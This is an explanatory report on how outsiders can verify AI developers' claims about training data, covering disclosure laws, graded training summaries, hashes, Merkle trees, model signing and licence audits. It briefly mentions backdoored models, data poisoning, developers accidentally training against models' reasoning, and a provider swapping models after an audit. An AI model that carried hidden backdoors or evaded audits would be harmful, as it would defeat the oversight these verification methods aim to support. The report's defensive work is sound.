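# Verifying where AI training data came from and how AI developers have behaved

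## What has to be verified, and why it cannot be looked up

Developers train an AI model by running a very large collection of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the model after each portion. That data heavily affects what the finished model can do and what legal trouble it may bring. The *provenance* of a model or dataset is the record of where it came from and what people did to it along the way. Outsiders rarely have that record. Instead, they have the developer's account and either the finished model or just a web service for sending it questions.

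Customers and regulators have mostly taken developers' accounts of their training data on trust. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) wrote that people relied on reputation, assuming that well-known companies would not lie. They doubted that this could last, because more and more developers can build models, some will have reason to deceive regulators, and states that build military systems may not believe each other at all. New law has done little to change this. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) pointed out that the EU AI Act requires detailed documentation but still leaves readers to trust the provider who wrote it.

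A *verifier* is whoever checks the developer's claim, and verifiers want different things. Publishers who sue over copyright have to show that a developer used their books. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that developers have to show the opposite. Companies that adopt a model want to know what legal risk they take on with it. A safety auditor may want to know whether the developer trained the model on the auditor's own test questions, or on texts about writing software exploits. Regulators check filings, and a foreign government may one day check compliance with a treaty limit. Developers have reasons not to tell any of them, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) names copyright liability and competitive advantage as two.

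A public agency might want a language model to help its staff draft letters. A developer offers one and states that it trained the model only on a declared corpus (a listed collection of texts), used no pirated books, and used no outputs from another company's model. The agency can read the list, but it cannot watch the training, which is already over. The obvious next step would be to inspect the model itself.

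### What training leaves behind

A model file contains billions of numbers called *weights*, which usually begin as random values. The training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next word or piece of a word, measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. At the end, each weight is its starting value plus the sum of all the shifts, and the file doesn't record which text caused which shift. Many different series of shifts can add up to the same weight, just as many different series of deposits and withdrawals can produce the same bank balance.

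*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, states that a language model does not keep its training data in their ordinary form and that its weights contain no links back to the sources. The survey illustrates the scale with FineWeb, a public collection of web text containing 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and taking up 44 terabytes, and DeepSeek-R1, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, those weights would fill about 1.3 terabytes.

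A model's weights retain some information about its training data. *WARP* (2026) estimated from the weights alone how a training set was divided among broad types of text, with a mean absolute error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-Small. Both models are small and old, and the method estimates only the mixture, not which files were used. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) selected a substitute set from a large pool of text that can be used to train a model of similar performance. The result is impressive, but it also means that a verifier cannot identify the training data from a model's performance. How much of the true set anyone could recover remains unknown.

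Asking the model is no better. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reproduces an answer in which DeepSeek-R1, prompted with a science-fiction story, named OpenAI as its developer. A model might give that answer because its maker trained it on outputs from OpenAI's models, or because its training data included some of the many web pages on which ChatGPT introduces itself.

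The agency also cannot verify the declared corpus simply by training a second model on it and comparing the two. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports an experiment that kept the architecture, training method and data constant and varied only the randomness in the starting values and data sampling. The weights were clearly different every time. Fixing the randomness helps, but hardware noise still keeps two runs from producing exactly the same numbers. Choi and colleagues also note that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers together.

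A match also does not prove that the weights came from the claimed dataset. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced *forging*, which means finding a different dataset, and a series of training steps on it, that leads to the same weights within some tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a verifier has to allow a tolerance because of the noise. A forger only has to match the weights to within that tolerance.

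The verifier therefore needs material from during training. Developers routinely save copies of the weights part-way through training, called *checkpoints*. A *training transcript* consists of these checkpoints, the data in the order it was used, the code and the settings. Choi and colleagues proposed that developers disclose the transcript to a trusted verifier, and they named the formal problem of convincing such a verifier *proof-of-training-data*.

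A transcript is weak evidence if its author can rewrite it later, but a cryptographic hash can expose such changes. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A developer who publishes the hash of its corpus makes a *commitment*. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but if the developer later hands over altered files, anyone who recomputes the hash will see that it doesn't match. A matching hash proves that the files are identical, but not whether they contain stolen books or whether the developer ever trained on them. The legal proposal in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) would therefore require an accused developer to produce hashed lists of all its datasets, along with the licences for outside data and a record of which checkpoints were derived from which.

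### Four kinds of claim

Statements about training tend to run several claims together, and no single kind of evidence covers all of them.

- An *inclusion claim* is the claim that the developer used certain data. A novelist who says that a company trained on her book makes one, and so does a company that says it put safety examples into the training.
- An *exclusion claim* is the claim that the developer did not use certain data or, in its broadest form, that it used nothing outside a declared set.
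- A *process claim* concerns how the training went: which model it started from, which filters and settings the developer applied, how much computing it took.
- A *conduct claim* is about behaviour. The developer will go on supplying the model that the auditor examined, say, or the AI system will stay within its permissions. Here the evidence is largely *conduct history*, meaning what a developer or an AI system is known to have done before, including promises kept and broken.

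The agency's model maker has made three exclusion claims that differ in scope. They depend on a process claim, since "only on the declared corpus" must hold for every stage of training and for any older model the maker started from. They also depend on the maker's conduct. Aguirre and Millet describe a provider who passes an honest audit with one model and then puts another into production, where users cannot tell the difference.

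Proof that a model's training data included a particular item doesn't establish everything people often want it to. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) separates three questions about a protected image: whether the developer used it, whether the developer had permission, and whether it materially influenced the model. A test that shows the image was used doesn't answer the other two questions.

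Some claims, such as "no outputs from another company's model", need rewording before anyone can check them. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They conceded that its base model had learned from the web and so had taken in whatever AI-generated text was already there. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company saying that it added no synthetic data to the base model's training, although some of the web pages held many answers written by OpenAI models. A developer may therefore not have collected outputs from a rival's model and still have some in its data. The agency should find out whether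 the claim is about what the developer collected or what its data contains.

### Why inclusion is easier to show than exclusion

Let $U$ be everything the developer actually used and $D$ the declared corpus. An inclusion claim about a text $x$ is the claim that $x \in U$. The broad exclusion claim is that $U \subseteq D$, and a narrower one about some collection $P$, such as a library of pirated books, is that $U \cap P = \varnothing$.

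One good trace is enough to show that a text was used in training. If a model continues a little-known novel word for word over several pages, the text was almost certainly in $U$. The trace doesn't show which file the text came from. A famous passage may have come from a hundred web pages that quote it, so a little-known novel makes a better test. If the novel is missing from $D$, the same trace also refutes the claim that the developer used nothing outside $D$.

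Shetty and colleagues observe that the usual tests for training data can detect use, but that failing to detect it is not evidence of absence. Their own method does produce positive evidence of non-use, but only for one named dataset, which the verifier must have. It would suit the agency's worry about a particular library of pirated books, but it cannot establish the broad claim, because data outside $D$ could be anything. Choi and colleagues faced the same problem, since a verifier who doesn't know which texts a developer secretly added cannot test the model for them.

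To establish $U \subseteq D$, a verifier needs an account of the whole run that ties every update to the weights to declared data and rules out unrecorded updates. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system built on this principle, which writes a linked record at each update during training and replays a sample of the updates to catch false entries. If a model's developer kept no such record, it is largely too late to establish $U \subseteq D$ for that model.

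Even when a developer discloses all of its training data, verifiers still have to search it. AI2 released the training data for its language model OLMo 2, which is about as favourable a case as a verifier will meet. To find documents that the model had never seen, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) searched all 13 components of that data, 8.3 tebibytes in total, for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words with candidate documents, and removed the 156 candidates that overlapped. It warns that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes more generally that even when researchers know a given sequence was in the training data, they often struggle to be certain that another was not.

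### Lying and not knowing

A false claim about training data may be an honest mistake, because the collections are too large for anyone to read and many developers build on datasets that someone else put together.

A dispute over Adobe's SlimLM, a family of small language models for document tasks on phones, comes close to the agency's problem. Adobe says it trained SlimLM on SlimPajama-627B, an open dataset that Cerebras released in 2023. The author Elizabeth Lyon sued Adobe, and TechRadar's *Adobe faces class action lawsuit after allegedly misusing authors work* reports her argument that SlimPajama derives from an earlier dataset, RedPajama, which allegedly includes Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026) reports a second author's suit, and a complaint filed in May, *Tanzer v Adobe Inc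 COMPLAINT May 18 2026* (2026), also alleges that SlimPajama contains Books3. Adobe has denied Lyon's allegations. If the plaintiffs are right about what the dataset contains, Adobe's statement that it used SlimPajama would still be true, and pirated books could have ended up in the model without anyone lying.

Developers also lose track of data they handle themselves. While investigating why early versions of Claude Opus 4 complied with harmful instructions, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the one fine-tuning dataset that contained such instructions; *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes the admission. The same model had picked up details from a paper on deceptive behaviour that Anthropic itself had published. Simon Willison quotes the company's remedy, which is to put machine-readable marker strings in such releases so that developers can filter them out of later training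 data. Developers can also be wrong about their training process. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written-out reasoning of several released models during training, against its own policy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic that went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. In each case the developer eventually reported the mistake, but before noticing it, the developer could have signed a false statement in good faith.

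Some developers give a partial account, which falls between a lie and an honest mistake. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as "commercially safe" and said that it had trained the model mainly on its own stock library. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reports that Adobe never made clear in its presentations and posts that some of the images came from rival AI systems. Those images were in the stock library itself, and The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images but its complicated* puts AI-generated images at about five percent of the training data. Aguirre and Millet expect many partial accounts even without malice, because developers under competitive pressure have reasons to under-report how much training, and how many unplanned changes, went into a working product.

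Penalties and sworn statements may deter a maker from lying, but they don't help when the maker has never checked what its corpus contains. The agency therefore needs to know what the maker did to find out whether the corpus held pirated books, as well as whether the maker tends to tell the truth.

### How much a piece of evidence counts

Since most of the available evidence is partial, a verifier needs some way to say how far each item should move its opinion. The *likelihood ratio* does this: it is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is false than if it is true. With invented numbers:

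Suppose a test flags 60 of every 100 models whose makers used pirated books, and 2 of every 100 whose makers did not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 60/2 = 30 in favor of the maker having used pirated books, and a negative result has a ratio of 40/98, or about 0.4.

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the agency had put the odds that the claim was false at one to four, a positive result would raise them to 7.5 to one, while a negative result would lower them only to about one to ten. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The maker's signature under "no pirated books" has a ratio close to 1 if the maker never searched its corpus, because it would have signed whether or not the corpus contained any. If the maker did search, and would have refused to sign after finding some, the signature is some evidence that the claim is true.

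## Reading what the developer declares about its data

A developer's written account of its data is more useful when it is specific. A statement such as "we trained on publicly available data" is no better as evidence than a signature from a developer that never searched its corpus. A named dataset with a download link is better evidence, because anyone can search it and might find that the developer's account is false. For each claim that matters to it, the agency should look for a statement in the declaration that would be false if the claim were false, and that someone other than the developer could check.

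### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an open-source model, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary covers every stage of training, and the provider must publish it by the day the model enters the market.

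| Part of the form | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, date on the EU market, any existing model it modified | The older model's data, which belong in that model's own summary |
| Size and content | Kinds of content, languages, latest collection date, one of three broad size ranges for each medium | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
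| Public datasets | Name and link of each "large" dataset | Names of smaller ones |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which media | Licensors and works |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known | Names, if not publicly known |
| Data crawled from the web | Name and behaviour of the crawler (the program that collects pages), dates, kinds of site, top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
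| User data | Whether it used people's interactions with its products, and which products | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the AI models on the market whose outputs it used | Names of models not on the market |
| Other sources | A description in words | Names and amounts |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Internal details of those steps |

The thresholds matter for the agency's question about pirated books because a developer may not have to name a dataset of them. A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text therefore doesn't have to name a text dataset of less than 300 billion tokens. A library of 200,000 pirated books, at a guessed 150,000 tokens each, would come to 30 billion, a tenth of the threshold.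 And if the books are part of a larger collection, as the plaintiffs suing Adobe say Books3 is part of SlimPajama, the developer fills in the field correctly by naming the larger collection.

Similarly, a provider could truthfully tick "No" under synthetic data even if it trained on outputs from another company's model. The synthetic-data part covers only material that the provider generated for training or had others generate. Ready-made public datasets of AI outputs belong under public datasets, and AI-written web pages belong with the crawled data.

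California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, count twelve categories of disclosure and point out that the law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. The statute's categories are:

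- the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- any cleaning or processing, the period of collection, the dates of first use, and any use of synthetic data.

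The copyright question is more direct than anything in the EU form, but a developer can answer it without naming any works. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's California disclosure as a list of broad types: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. A novelist can't tell from this list whether the training data includes her book. Sharron and colleagues see California's Unfair Competition Law as a possible route to enforcement. Japan's code of August 2026 is not binding.

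### What developers have published

The EU duty had little visible effect on the largest companies in its first year. It applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027. OpenAI and Google included very brief descriptions of their data in the documents accompanying their models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged these descriptions far less detailed than the duty requires.

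Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, as they report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). In March they repeated the finding in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* and suggested that companies were making use of the year without enforcement. They did find four summaries from smaller developers, and a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 that closely resembled the official form.

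To grade these five summaries, they broke the form into 242 questions. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and important questions carry more weight. Each question belongs to one of six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. One evaluator scored each summary and a second checked the result.

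| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Phi-4 failed. Microsoft answered the form's question about the use of public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the part on user data. Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the file as its official summary.

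These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The evaluators worked from the documents, so a high mark for correctness doesn't mean that anyone compared the answers with the training data. Bria got an A for usefulness, but its summary gives a reader little to check, because the company declares that it used only licensed data and the form requires almost no detail about such data. Each grade also covers only one document. SmolLM3 is a modified version of an earlier model, and its summary gives no details of that model, so an agency that wants to know about every stage of training would have to ask Hugging Face about the earlier model.

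Many more summaries appeared around the enforcement date. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before the Commission's powers began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which hosts the grading project, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. By 2 December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. The tracker also listed 46 models that, in the lab's view, needed a summary and had none. Small developers such as Pleias ranked highest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all published something by then, but none had a grade above C+ on either measure.

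In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires a list. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions, so nobody could look up which pages were included. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries, and came across several more or less by accident. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on how much they disclose. Orr reports that its December 2025 edition also found training data, particularly how developers acquire it, to be among the most opaque aspects of AI systems.

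The Commission has started to use its powers, but reports so far describe requests for information, not penalties. In late August it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies on their safety and security measures. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that such requests don't establish a breach. A provider that breaks the summary rule can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

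### A detailed declaration and a thin one

Apertus 1.5 is a family of open models from Switzerland. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the Swiss National AI Institute lists 18 large datasets, six each for text, audio and images. It gives a licence for each and a link for nearly all. It also links to what it calls an exhaustive list of the smaller datasets and to the code that prepared the data, although part of the code for version 1.5 had not yet been released.

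With that much detail, a reader can find problems from the document alone. The institute states that it excludes data under "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. Yet it lists the licence of one speech dataset, People's Speech, as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", where SA means share-alike. It explains that it used only the parts of two other mixed datasets that complied with its policy, but it doesn't say this about People's Speech. There may be a simple explanation, and the agency would know what to ask.

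A publisher who suspects that Apertus was trained on its books can download the named datasets and search them. A match would not prove that the model was trained on the matching text, because the institute filtered the datasets before training. It says it removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, including pages from crawls going back to 2013. The publisher would need the filtered data, or the code to reproduce it, to find out whether a given page was kept.

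The institute also says that it left about one token in 50 out of the prediction exercise to stop the model from memorising long passages. So if Apertus can't continue a novel word for word, that is even weaker evidence than usual that the novel was not in the training data.

Even this summary is incomplete. The institute ticked "Yes" for crawlers but gave no name, dates or domains. It also ticked "Yes" for synthetic data but named no model, so the agency could not use the summary to check a claim about rivals' outputs. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), a page by the AI Accountability Lab, records that in August the lab gave the crawler part 2.35% for transparency and the whole document a C. The lab gave the synthetic-data part 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the missing model names. By December the tracker showed a B+ for transparency. Whatever the overall grade, a buyer should read the fields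 relevant to its question.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is about as long but much harder to check. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, without giving a version. Where the form requires a list of domains, OpenAI gives categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "document-hosting and sharing services". When asked whether it had concluded commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", instead of ticking "Yes" or "No". It describes the private data it obtained from third parties as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

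Other answers need careful reading. OpenAI ticked "No" for data from users' interactions with the model but "Yes" for data from its other products, "such as ChatGPT, and Codex". The "No" may mean only that nobody outside the company had used Astra before its release. A customer who read only that answer could easily conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on people's chats. OpenAI also dates its own crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. That date may refer to the web pages themselves or to someone else's crawls, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in the summary.

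Outsiders can test a few of the answers. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says that it is designed to obey robots.txt, the file where website owners list what crawlers should leave alone. A website owner can check that statement against the site's server logs. OpenAI also names three of its own models as sources of synthetic data and says that it used "third-party models", which it does not name. The same answer from the agency's maker would cast doubt on its claim to have used no outputs from another company's model.

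OpenAI says that it filtered out domains known for persistent copyright infringement, using a US government list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal". The list is public, but that wording doesn't commit OpenAI to excluding every site on it. The filter would also miss a pirated book that someone had uploaded to an ordinary document-sharing site. The agency would need a direct answer on whether anyone searched the corpus for pirated books and what they found.

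### Trade secrets

Developers object that detailed declarations would give away valuable information. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI told the court the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection and force it to share valuable data without compensation. xAI also argued that the law is too vague and compels speech. The commercial worry is reasonable, because finding good data takes time and money, and a competitor who reads the declaration can go straight to the same sources.

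The campaign group CAIDP replies in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a selection can be valuable even when every item in it belongs to someone else. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues instead that the disclosures are ordinary commercial speech, facts that help consumers choose between products.

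The European Commission tried to address the objection when it designed its form. Developers don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources, exactly how they curated the data, or who licensed data to them, which protects much of what a competitor would want to copy. The objection remains strongest for the list of crawled domains, which could show a rival where to look for data. It is weak for details such as which version of Common Crawl a developer used, since everyone already has access to the archive.

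In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continues. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not rule that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California filed its answer in July, and CAIDP expected an opinion before the end of the year.

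Whatever the courts decide, secrecy is a much weaker reason for refusing to show a list to a customer under a confidentiality agreement than for refusing to publish it. The agency can ask to see the list on those terms. If the maker still refuses, the agency won't know whether the maker is protecting a secret or avoiding a lawsuit.

### What a full summary would still leave out

Orr mainly argues that even a complete list of contents would not explain why the developer chose them. Outsiders don't know how the big companies' crawlers find new pages or rank them for collection, and he cites research showing that such methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. He adds that people build datasets by trial and error, then write tidy documentation that makes their choices look inevitable.

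For a buyer, the missing choices include how hard the developer looked for unlawful material. The EU form has a field for this, where OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, matching against known files and trained classifiers. A reader can't tell which of these OpenAI applied to Astra's data or how much they caught. Orr is right that such answers matter, but they would still come from the developer, and a stated reason would be harder for an outsider to check than the name of a dataset.

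A declaration is the developer's own account of its data, and neither law requires the developer to prove it. The Commission expects providers to fill in the form accurately and in good faith. Its AI Office may check whether they have filled it in correctly, but the Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used any particular work. Developers also do not have to attach the data files, their hashes or any record of the training run. The threat of a fine makes a declaration somewhat more credible, but only to the extent that the developer thinks someone could catch it lying. A developer that left a pirated library out of its summary would have little to fear unless someone discovered the omission by other means.

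## Tracing data files back to their source

Someone can discover such an omission by tracing the data files from the training run back to their sources. Courts expect the police to keep a *chain of custody* for evidence, a record of who held an item and what they did with it. A dataset needs a similar record because the files a training program reads are usually several steps away from anything a person wrote.

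### From web page to training run

| Step | What happens | What the record has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A crawler saves web pages, or the developer buys, downloads or generates files | Source, date, terms of use, hash of the raw files |
| Filtering | Programs extract the text and remove duplicates, spam and unwanted languages | Code and settings, hashes of the input and the output |
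| Labelling | People or AI models add topics, quality scores or preferred answers | Who or which model added them, and under what instructions |
| Mixing | The developer decides how much of each source to include and how often to repeat it | Proportions, and the list of files in the final mix |
| Use | The training program reads the mix in batches | Which run read which files, and in what order |

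Each processing step produces new files, so a hash taken at one step won't match the files from the next. Filters discard most of what a crawler collects. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran web pages with comment sections through filters like those AI2 used for its open training corpus Dolma 3, and only 7.2% came through. A useful record therefore links the hash of each step's output to the hash of its input and to the code that produced it. Anyone who has the input can then rerun the filter and compare the output with the recorded hash. Nobody can rerun a human labeller's judgement, so the record has to name the labeller.

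The record of where data came from is often lost when one developer hands a dataset to another. If the plaintiffs suing Adobe are right about SlimPajama, a buyer who looked only at its name would have missed the pirated books in it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers generally treat popular collections as single objects, although other people have often repackaged and relicensed the contents several times.

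The last step, from the planned data mix to the actual training run, can also go wrong. Anthropic accidentally left a fine-tuning dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training, so a record that stopped at the planned mix would have wrongly listed that dataset as used. Hohensinner and colleagues note that sources change over time and earlier versions may become inaccessible, so developers can't always correct a record later.

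### One hash for eight files

A developer could commit itself to a corpus by publishing a hash of every file, but the list would be very long. A *Merkle tree* reduces the list to one hash. In an example with eight files, $F_1$ to $F_8$, $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins two hashes end to end.

1. The developer hashes each file, which gives eight hashes: $h_1 = H(F_1)$, and so on up to $h_8$.
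2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: $h_{12} = H(h_1 \Vert h_2)$, then $h_{34}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$.
3. It does the same with those four, which gives $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$.
4. It hashes the last two together and publishes the result, the *root*: $R = H(h_{1234} \Vert h_{5678})$.

If the developer later alters one letter of $F_3$, $h_3$ changes, and so do $h_{34}$, $h_{1234}$ and $R$. The root therefore commits the developer to all eight files and to their order.

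Suppose the agency wants proof that $F_3$ belongs to the corpus. The developer gives it the file and three hashes, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The agency hashes the file to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$ to get $h_{1234}$, and combines that with $h_{5678}$. If the result equals $R$, the file was in the tree. The agency has not seen the other seven files. To cheat, the developer would have to find a different file with the same hash, and nobody knows how to do that with a modern hash function.

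Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the proof. For a million files, the developer sends 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

This lets the agency inspect a confidential corpus with little effort. The agency waits until the developer has published the root, picks file numbers at random, and asks for those files with their proofs. If one file in a hundred contains pirated books, a sample of 300 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one such file. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the chance falls to about 3%.

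Proving that a file is absent takes more work. The developer can sort the hashes before building the tree, then show the two adjacent hashes that the missing one would fall between. This works only if someone has checked that the hashes are sorted, and it only rules out an exact copy, because adding one space to a pirated novel changes its hash.

The root also covers only the declared corpus $D$, so it can't show whether the developer trained on other files too. However, verifiers who replay parts of a training run use such commitments to stop the developer from swapping the data.

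### Signing data and models

A root hash doesn't show who published it, but a developer can show this by signing a *manifest* with a secret key. The manifest lists the files, their hashes and whatever the developer states about them, such as sources, licences and dates. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the manifest since it was signed.

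*Model signing* applies the same method to the files of a finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, offers a tool that the agency could use to check that the weights it downloads are the ones the model's maker signed. If an auditor has recorded the hash of the model it examined, the agency could also check that it is getting that model. This would prevent the post-audit switch that Aguirre and Millet describe, but only if the agency runs the model on its own computers. A customer of a web service never receives the weights, and would need something like a signed statement from the hardware that runs the model.

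Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that would run such checks automatically. An organisation would put it in front of every system where it trains or runs models, and outside models, datasets and software packages would have to pass through it. Suppliers would provide two sets of claims:

- *Training claims* name the datasets with their versions and hashes, the code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware and the logs.
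- *Release claims* cover the file's identity and format, any program code packed in with the weights, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions that the model needs.

The supplier signs the claims together with the hash of the file they describe, so nobody can move them to a different file. The gate refuses file formats that can run hidden code when opened, verifies any signatures and provenance statements, and scans for malicious code. For risky items, it can also use warning signs from a trial run, such as unexpected attempts to connect to the internet. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records why. If a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in an unsafe format, for example, the gate quarantines it and lists what the supplier would have to fix.

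Nobody knows yet how well this would work. Tan and colleagues' four-page position paper, published in March 2026, outlines an evaluation but reports no results. They plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, on malicious files collected from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and on models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular phrase triggers. They also plan to measure delays, false alarms, and how often staff can tell from a quarantine record what to do next. They concede that scanning the files can't fully detect backdoors.

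The agency would also learn little about the data from the gate. The gate could confirm that the maker signed a statement naming a version of SlimPajama with a particular hash, but it wouldn't search SlimPajama for pirated books. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be wrong or leave out something the signer never knew.

### Licences

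A developer who copies a dataset's licence from the site where it found the data may sign a manifest that lists the wrong licence. To find out how often such labels are wrong, Longpre and colleagues examined 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, they gathered the licences reported on GitHub, on Hugging Face and in research papers, and looked for one that the creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by what use they allow, whether users must credit the source, and whether adaptations must carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms.

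Over 72% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". Longpre and colleagues reduced that share to 30% by checking the creators' own statements, so the creators had supplied much of the missing information, but it had not been carried over to the hosting sites. They put the error rate on hosting sites above 50%. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of use from the one the original author chose, and the site's label was often more permissive.

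These figures cover fine-tuning datasets in 2023, and the rates for large web collections may be quite different. The figures also depend on what creators said about their own work. If a creator had copied other people's novels and released them under a generous licence, Longpre and colleagues would have recorded that licence as correct.

Later audits suggest that the problem persists. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three permissive licences. These licences allow almost any use but require people to pass on the licence text, which 96.5% of the datasets lacked. Only about 28% of the models trained on datasets with complete notices kept those notices. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without them may fall outside the licence. Still, a missing text file seems less serious than a wrong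 label, because a creator who chose the label but forgot the file probably meant to permit the use.

Restrictions that disappear along the way are more worrying. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, developers of the application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The agency should therefore ask for the licence at the original source of each dataset, with a link to it.

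### Changed and poisoned web pages

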